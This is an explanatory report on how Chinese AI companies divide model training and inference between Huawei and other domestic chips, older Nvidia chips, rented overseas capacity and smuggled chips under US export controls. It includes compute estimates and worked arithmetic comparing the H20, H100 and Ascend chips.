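# How Chinese AI companies divide training and inference between domestic chips and older Nvidia chips under export limits

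## What chips can Chinese AI companies still get?

Chinese AI companies develop and run their models on a mix of chips, including chips designed in China, Nvidia chips from earlier years, and newer Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad. They divide their work this way because the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the American chips that Washington does allow.

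These chips are accelerators, processors built for the large matrix calculations that make up most of an AI model's work. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The leading Chinese line is Ascend, from the telecommunications company Huawei.

AI companies need accelerators at every stage of training and running a model. Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of data. Post-training then adjusts the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on example answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is updated based on the score for each attempt. Inference means running the finished model, either to answer users or to generate data.

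How useful an accelerator is for training and inference depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data in and out of memory), and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. US regulators have limited different properties at different times, and those choices largely determined which older Nvidia chips are now in China.

### Chips made to fit the rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, imposed the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and the H800, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Over the next year, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s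 and 116,000 H800s, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. They had bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls.

A year later BIS closed that route with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed and so ruled out the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the same generation, but its memory bandwidth is unusually high for its class, which suits it to inference. The H20 far outsold the earlier models. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.5 million were sold before sales stopped in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the value of those imports at almost $18 billion in its study of chip smuggling, *Diversion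 and resale* (2026).

In April 2025 the US Commerce Department stopped sales of the H20 to China by requiring a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself and said it would grant the licences. According to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that the far stronger H200 could also be sold to China.

BIS put that decision into force on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, but now considers them case by case if the chip stays under limits on computing performance and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second). Both limits are high enough to allow the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of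 what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users.

### Beijing's refusal

None of this led to sales. After the July 2025 reversal, the Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. American regulators approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings, Nvidia had not sold them any by mid-May 2026. Trump said the Chinese had bought none "because they chose not to."

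The government made this choice more than the companies did. Brookings expects that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese AI companies would gladly take more American computing power, since the shortage keeps their models months behind the US frontier. Some also have reason to prefer American chips to Huawei's Ascend, because Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud services and AI models. A few of these companies are developing their own chips partly to avoid relying on a rival.

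One motive the commentary offers for China's refusal of the H200 is industrial policy. Each H200 that a Chinese cloud company installs takes an order away from a Chinese chip designer and gives programmers less reason to make their software work on local hardware. The commentary compares this to bank cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years, at some cost to merchants, while its own network, UnionPay, grew. Another motive is distrust of Washington, which allowed the H20, stopped it and allowed it again within about two years. A company that had rebuilt its plans around the H200 could expect the same treatment. The commentary quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who warns of renewed dependency on a platform that Washington "has repeatedly demonstrated it is willing to restrict."

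Outside commentators have inferred these motives from official behaviour, so they present them tentatively. The distrust argument has better support because the sequence of decisions over the H20 is documented. The claim that China no longer needs American chips is much harder to reconcile with the effort Chinese companies have made to rent them.

Beijing has reportedly pressured companies over both which chips they buy and how they use them. It reportedly asked them to use domestic chips for training as well, then later relaxed that demand.

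### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could still lawfully rent them. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship such chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its premises in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre company could therefore import Nvidia's newest chips and lease them to ByteDance.

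Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips through foreign cloud providers. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie expects Chinese customers to take much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was trying to find out how much Chinese companies rented, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. By 12 November Chinese companies were hurrying to secure more capacity before any new restriction, according to three unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

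The restriction took effect a week later. Its official text is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and BIS (2026) described it to the press as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

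*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the unit in which US export rules measure chips. It is the number of dense operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Multiplying by the bits makes scores comparable across number formats, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for either.

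For the H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the sum is short:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have capped many countries' chip imports at 790 million TPP. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates that cap with roughly 50,000 H100s, which again works out to about 15,800 TPP per H100.

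The threshold is therefore about 95 servers of eight H100s each. A B200 has about two and a half times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so about 300 B200s reach the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are about fifty times that number. The rule counts only the computing that Chinese-owned customers can reach, so a large operator can stay under the threshold by leasing them only a few hundred chips. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, but that is true only of a site's total computing. The rule also adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share work and data as one system, so a customer cannot simply spread a big order over many small sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method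 before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." BIS will review applications case by case, and it is unclear how many it will grant. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. This exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance.

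The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. It also tightens the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for Chinese designers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). By 1 December Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

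### Four pools of computing

Four years of rules and refusals have left Chinese AI companies with four sources of computing power: the older Nvidia chips they already own, domestic chips, capacity they rent abroad, and smuggled chips. Analysts compare the four in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. ChinaTalk has estimated all four, and Epoch AI has separately estimated smuggling. The estimates go up to roughly the start of 2026, so they leave out most of this year's Chinese production.

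| Pool | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Nvidia chips, bought legally (with a few from AMD) | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Well |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Fairly well in units, less so in performance |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Poorly |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (ChinaTalk); 660,000 (Epoch AI) | 194,000 to 1.3 million; 290,000 to 1.6 million | Poorly |

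With ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling included, the total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. In ChinaTalk's demand-side companion to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second analyst estimated how much computing China's models would need and reached almost the same number. But the analyst describes a good part of the method as guesswork and acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong by amounts that happen to match.

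The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. The A100 count is less certain because Nvidia sold the same version worldwide, so China's share is an estimate. The table's H100-equivalents understate the capacity available for inference. The 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving a model to users. The pool may also be shrinking as chips burn out, and nobody has subtracted those losses from the total.

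Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic pool, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, is next by number with about 470,000, but its chips are much weaker and add only about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 200,000 chips. Company reports make these unit counts fairly dependable, but the chips' performance in practice is less certain because the conversion to H100-equivalents relies on the makers' own specifications.

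Epoch AI started its estimate of smuggled chips from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. To account for undetected shipments, Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with 25% as the middle value, which is a large part of why its final range is so wide. It then makes a second estimate by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each is likely to sell, and combines the two. Epoch's result is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful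 Blackwells. A single event can change either figure substantially. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Rented capacity may be the largest pool, and it is the least understood. Cloud companies do not publish how much they lease to Chinese customers, so ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives no central figure, only bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound reflects how much capacity American cloud companies own beyond what US AI labs rent from them, so it is not evidence that Chinese companies rent that much. Brookings calls the practice marginal but gives no count, and the Tencent contract alone comes to about 37,500 H100-equivalents.

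Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run needs fast links between the chips inside a data centre, not between the data centre and its customer.

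## Why does a weaker chip matter less for serving a model than for training one?

The H20 can rival the H100 at serving a model, even though it does arithmetic much more slowly. Training is mostly arithmetic, so the H20 trains at roughly a seventh of the H100's speed. When generating answers, a chip spends most of its time reading data from memory, which the H20 does slightly faster than the H100.

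### Training

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, while running the finished model takes only two. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Both training and running a model require one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes four more operations per parameter, two to work out the correction to the parameter and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which Google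 DeepMind researchers published in 2025, gives the full derivation.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimates that training it took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirty-third of what training on the same text would have taken with every parameter active. The rule leaves out some computation, including attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), so it gives only a rough estimate of a training run's size.

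Converting compute into time requires the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. MFU never reaches 100%, because chips lose time moving data and waiting for each other.

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × MFU)

How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* applies this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 44 days on 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p accelerators at 40% MFU. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and an H20 does 148 trillion. At 40% MFU, the same training run would take 18 days on 10,000 H100s and 123 days on 10,000 H20s, and the H20's faster memory does little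 to close that gap.

Training also takes much more memory than serving. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 GB in 16-bit form. The optimiser, which sets how far to move each parameter, stores extra values for each one, adding 560 GB. The program must also store gradients (the calculated corrections to the parameters) and many intermediate results for the backward pass. The intermediate results alone take about 21 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens. 225 TPUs could hold all of this, but they would need about 1,750 days to do the arithmetic, so developers use thousands of chips. Memory can still be the tighter limit when developers train a very large mixture-of-experts model on chips with little memory, and Meituan named it as the main bottleneck for LongCat.

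Thousands of chips training one model have to stay synchronized. In the Llama example, each chip handles about 468 of the 4 million tokens in a batch. The chips then combine their gradients and update the weights before any starts the next batch. The run repeats this more than 3.5 million times, about once per second.

Training therefore depends heavily on how fast the chips can exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, each chip works on its own tokens and collects the model's weights from the others as it needs them. The textbook calculates that a TPU v5p would need at least 850 tokens per step to keep its arithmetic units busy this way, so 468 is too few. Engineers can lower the minimum to about 113 by also splitting individual calculations between chips. Training is harder on a cluster of many weak chips than on one of fewer strong chips, because each weak chip handles fewer tokens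 per step but still has to collect the same weights, so it needs links as fast as a strong chip's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also identifies these links as what keeps chips from waiting for data during training. The A800 and H800 have slower links, which puts them at a disadvantage for training.

A cluster also runs only as fast as its slowest chip, and Cunningham notes that one slow or failed machine can delay thousands of others. After a failure, operators typically reload the last saved state of the model and repeat the work done since. Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every four to five hours. It takes about 67,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size would have a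 failure roughly every 40 minutes.

### Prefill and decode

Serving a model has two phases with very different demands, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's whole prompt in one pass. Prompts often run to thousands of tokens, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of calculations. Fetching takes little time compared with the calculations, so arithmetic speed limits prefill, as it does training.

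The second phase is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot calculate several at once for the same user. It has to fetch the weights again for every token, and it does only two operations with each weight. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and most of the arithmetic units sit idle. *AMMA*, a 2026 paper proposing a chip built around memory, found that an H100 running the attention calculations of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for a single user used over 90% of its memory bandwidth and under 5% of its arithmetic capacity.

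Attention also puts demands on memory during decode, because the model needs information about every earlier token in the conversation. Recalculating it for each new token would be very slow, so the serving software stores it in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers it holds per token). Each user needs a separate cache, which grows with the conversation. How To Scale Your Model gives a size of 160 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B in 8-bit form, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB.

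### The H20 against the H100

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 70 GB in 8-bit form, at one byte per parameter. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the H100 has 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) and a dense speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and a speed of 296 trillion operations per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

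To write one token, the chip has to read all the weights once:

H20: 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds

H100: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 milliseconds

A single user could therefore get at most 57 tokens per second from the H20 and 48 from the H100, although the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. The arithmetic for one token, 140 billion operations, takes the H20 about 0.5 milliseconds and the H100 less than 0.1 milliseconds.

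Operators rarely serve one user at a time, because it wastes the chip. They group users into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. The reading time stays the same as the batch grows, while the arithmetic increases with every user. At some point the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With 8-bit weights and two operations per weight, that point is:

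batch limit = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

H20: 296 ÷ (2 × 4.0) = 37

H100: 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35) ≈ 295

Below the limit, an extra user adds almost no processing time, since the chip has to read the weights anyway. Above it, each extra user slows everyone down and the chip's total output stops growing. The table shows the theoretical best for each chip, leaving out the KV caches.

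| Users in the batch | H20, time per token | H20, total tokens per second | H100, time per token | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 21 ms | 48 |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 2,100 | 21 ms | 1,800 |
| 100 | 47 ms | 2,100 | 21 ms | 4,800 |
| 295 | 140 ms | 2,100 | 21 ms | 14,100 |

A chip costs about the same per hour however many people share it, so the cost per user falls until the batch reaches the chip's limit. If the two chips cost the same to run, the H20 would be about 16% cheaper per user at a batch of 37. But the H100 could keep adding users up to 295, and at that size the H20 would cost nearly seven times as much per user. A company loses little by using H20s if it has few simultaneous users or keeps its batches small because it promises very fast replies, but it loses much more if it wants the lowest possible price per token from huge batches.

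In practice the gap is usually smaller than that, because the caches need room and bandwidth too. After loading the weights, one H100 has 10 GB left, enough for seven conversations of 8,000 tokens. One H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 19. Neither can get near its batch limit alone, so operators spread the model over several chips. How To Scale Your Model gives a formula for the time per token that includes the caches:

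time per token = (all caches ÷ bandwidth) + the longer of (arithmetic time, time to read the weights)

Consider a server with eight H100s and another with eight H20s, each serving 295 users with 8,000-token conversations. The caches now come to almost 400 GB, far more than the 70 GB of weights. By the formula, the H100s take about 17 milliseconds per token and the H20s about 30. The H100's advantage has dropped from nearly seven times to 1.7, because both servers spend so much of their time reading caches. (The formula ignores the time the eight chips need to exchange data with each other.)

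### Larger models and longer prompts

Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which makes weak arithmetic matter even less during decode. Different tokens need different experts, so the chips must read nearly all the weights for a large batch, but they use only a few of those weights to compute each token. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) analyzed a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active, on 16 H20s. If only the weights mattered, the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck would rise from 37 to about 670. Attention over 8,000-token conversations lowers it to about 225. With the simplest way of dividing the model between the chips, the caches fill the memory at about 70 users, well below that limit. Another way of dividing it makes room for about 644 users, enough that the H20's weak arithmetic could matter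 again. Liu calculated these limits from chip specifications and some cluster measurements, and had not yet checked them against full serving tests.

The H20 can also be a poor match for a model designed for another chip. Some newer forms of attention save memory by doing more arithmetic with each byte they read, which suits a chip like the H800. The H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory, can do only about a tenth as much arithmetic per byte as the H800. *GQLA* (2026), which proposes a form of attention that can adapt to either chip, notes that a method tuned for the H800 reaches the H20-3e's arithmetic limit and leaves some of the chip's memory bandwidth unused.

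The H20's disadvantage is clearest in prefill. Liu calculates that 16 H20s need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,000-token prompt with the DeepSeek-sized model, while 16 H100s need about 38, assuming 50% MFU on both. The user therefore waits longer for the first word. A quarter of a second is tolerable in a chat, but the delay grows with the prompt's length, and people who ask a model to work on long documents or large codebases send very long prompts.

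Prefill and decode have different hardware needs, so an operator can run them on different chips, and chip designers have started to build for one or the other. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads memory faster, at 4.8 TB/s, which mainly helps decode. Epoch AI describes the 950PR, one of two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950, as optimised for prefill.

### Independent copies

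A company with millions of users runs many copies of its model, each on its own group of chips. Every copy has the full set of weights and serves its own users, so the copies exchange almost no data. If one fails, its users have to resend their requests, but the others keep running. An operator can add copies a few at a time, in different buildings or on different makes of chip. None of this is easy in a large training run, because all the chips are updating the same set of weights.

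The chips running a single copy of a model still need fast links to each other. In Liu's example with 16 H20s, exchanging data takes about 9 milliseconds per token, compared with about 20 milliseconds for reading memory. But a fast network among 16 chips is much easier to build than one among 10,000.

### Post-training

How much post-training resembles training or serving depends on the method. Fine-tuning a whole model on example answers is ordinary training on less data, and the chips still have to calculate and exchange gradients at every step. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, because the model must produce answers to score, often many for each task, before the developer can update its weights.

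According to Cunningham, modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating these answers. An update takes three times as many operations per token as generation, but generation can take longer because it is decode, which uses the chip's arithmetic poorly. In Liu's example, H20s running at 80% of their memory bandwidth with 64 users reach an MFU of only 12%. Independent copies of the model can generate the answers, so this work suits chips that are too slow or too poorly connected for pre-training. The updates still run better on a well-connected cluster of strong chips, and each new version of the weights has to reach all the copies.

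### Huawei's Ascend against Nvidia's GB300

The H20 is an unusual chip, with an H100-class memory system and little arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend chips are behind Nvidia's best in both respects, but the same pattern appears. Cunningham compared recent Ascends with the GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to check a claim by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors has Liang saying that about 16,000 Huawei accelerators were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham's estimates, from August 2026, show how many Ascends it takes to match one GB300:

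| What is compared | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic and inference | about 3 to 5 |
| Frontier training | about 8 to 10 |

Liang's four to one is therefore reasonable for inference but too generous for training. All three ratios come from specifications and modelling, and nobody has tested them by running both chips on the same work. The memory ratio is for the Ascend 950DT, which was not due until late 2026. The inference ratio assumes software tuned for Ascend and a minimum speed for each user, and it covers only two DeepSeek models and LongCat.

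The training ratio depends on the most assumptions. Cunningham assumes an MFU of about 30% for Ascend, which Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 chips, and then allows for further losses to communication, failures and restarts. The size of those losses is uncertain. For LongCat's run, Cunningham assumes that the cluster made progress between 40% and 75% of the time, and a run at the low end would take nearly twice as long as one at the high end. The difference in the chips' raw arithmetic speed accounts for a gap of about five to one, so the rest, up to a factor of two, must come from how well each cluster keeps its chips busy. Better software and networks could narrow that part of the gap without a better chip.

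If the estimates are roughly right, four Ascends can replace one GB300 for serving, but at most half of one in a frontier training run. A company with both kinds of chip therefore has a strong reason to divide the work between them.

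## Which work do Chinese companies put on which chips?

Chinese AI companies have trained most of their largest models on Nvidia chips. They use Chinese chips for smaller training jobs and, increasingly, for serving users. Few publish the details, so outsiders rely on company statements, officials and anonymous sources, and since November 2026 also on traces that Nvidia's hardware leaves in a model's published weights.

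### The division in 2025

In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing four people with direct knowledge of the work, that Alibaba and Baidu had begun training models on chips they had designed themselves. According to a Reuters summary, Alibaba had used its own chips for smaller models since early that year, while Baidu was trying out its Kunlun P800 on new versions of its Ernie model. Three employees who had used Alibaba's chip thought it could compete with Nvidia's H20. Both companies still developed their most advanced models on Nvidia chips.

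DeepSeek divided its training in much the same way. Three people told The Information in 2025 that the company had decided to train some smaller models on Huawei's chips after the government pressed technology companies to use more Chinese hardware. DeepSeek kept Nvidia chips for its largest and most powerful models.

All of this came from anonymous sources, but a named executive has since described something similar at ByteDance. On 5 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training there, said ByteDance had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models, released in 2025, on Chinese chips. ByteDance expects that experience to help with larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). In the text of the speech (王, 2026, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*), Zhu was more cautious about the largest runs, saying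 that Chinese chips may provide key support for large-scale training in the future, which suggests that they do not yet do so at ByteDance.

### The largest training runs

ByteDance and Alibaba trained their main models, Doubao and Qwen, on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Financial Times reporting cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

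A model's published weights can also provide evidence of which chip it was trained on. A developer begins training by filling the weights with random numbers. The order in which an Nvidia chip produces these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores it has, and faint traces of the starting values survive training. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, Will DePue recovered these traces and searched for the combination of chip and settings that would reproduce them. For all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware, the method gave the same answer.

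DePue found that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had changed chips. Their earlier models match Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H200 and H800. DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) match Blackwell, as do recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.AI and Tencent still match Hopper. The method cannot distinguish an H800, which Chinese companies could once buy legally, from an H100 or H200, and it cannot cover closed models such as Doubao.

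A match shows which chip created the starting weights, but it is only indirect evidence of which chip ran the months of training that followed. A developer could start a model on one chip and train it on another, but this would take extra work for no obvious benefit, so a Blackwell match is good evidence of Blackwell training. It doesn't show where the chips were, or whether the company rented, bought or smuggled them.

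Moonshot and Z.AI both seem to need computing capacity abroad. The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with Moonshot, that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026. One source said the new US rule could delay the release until 2027. Another cause of that delay is that American companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers.

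Chinese chips were slow to come into use for pre-training top models. As late as June 2026, Shen knew of no top Chinese model that had been pre-trained on them (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026). In September, the Chinese technology site 快科技 looked at models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Baidu's Ernie 5.0, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and reported that none of their developers had advertised training on Chinese chips (*DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数*, 2026). The lack of announcements is some evidence that these models were trained on other chips, since a Chinese company has good reason to announce a training run on Chinese ones, but it is weak evidence.

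Two companies have now said they trained or are training a model on chips other than Nvidia's. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", and DePue found no trace of Nvidia in the model's weights. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is many accelerators joined by fast links to work as one machine.) TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company was training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips.

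It is not clear how much of that training runs on T-Head chips. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports from the same call that Alibaba's own hardware will take on training and inference "gradually". Alibaba (2026) had announced in September that Qwen 4 was in training, but did not attribute the work to any one chip. Wu was also speaking to investors on the day the US rule on rented chips took effect, when they would have wanted to hear that Alibaba had an alternative.

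### Serving users

Chinese chips are much better established in inference than in training. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published the production code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Alibaba serves models on Chinese chips through Bailian, the platform where its cloud customers use AI models, as Wu confirmed on the November call, according to 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026).

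ByteDance needs a lot of inference because it runs AI in its consumer apps, search, advertising and assistants. In 2026 it turned to several Chinese suppliers. Huawei and Cambricon are long-standing ones, and *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) reports that it also planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from the Shanghai designer Iluvatar CoreX. ByteDance is also developing its own inference chips, according to eWeek.

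Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026, according to one person quoted in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The source did not say what Tencent runs on these chips, but it is most likely inference, given what the other companies do.

MiniMax, a smaller developer, seems to use different chips for training and inference. Its M3 model, from June 2026, matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips in DePue's analysis. Its newer M4 runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890, according to *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026). That report covers deployment and does not specify which chips MiniMax used to train M4.

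### The hardware behind DeepSeek V4

V4's hardware has caused more argument than any other model's. In February 2026, two months before V4's release, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official believed the chips were in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would probably violate US export controls. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The Information had earlier reported that DeepSeek smuggled chips into China to train the model.

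An unnamed official's statement without evidence is weak support on its own for such a serious charge. DePue's analysis strengthens the case considerably because it relies on the published weights rather than on intelligence. It matches V4-Flash, the smaller version, to the B200 or B300 and V4-Pro to the GB200 or GB300, all Blackwell chips. DePue confirmed the V4-Flash match on physical chips. The official had also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American hardware before the release, but this one remained in the published weights.

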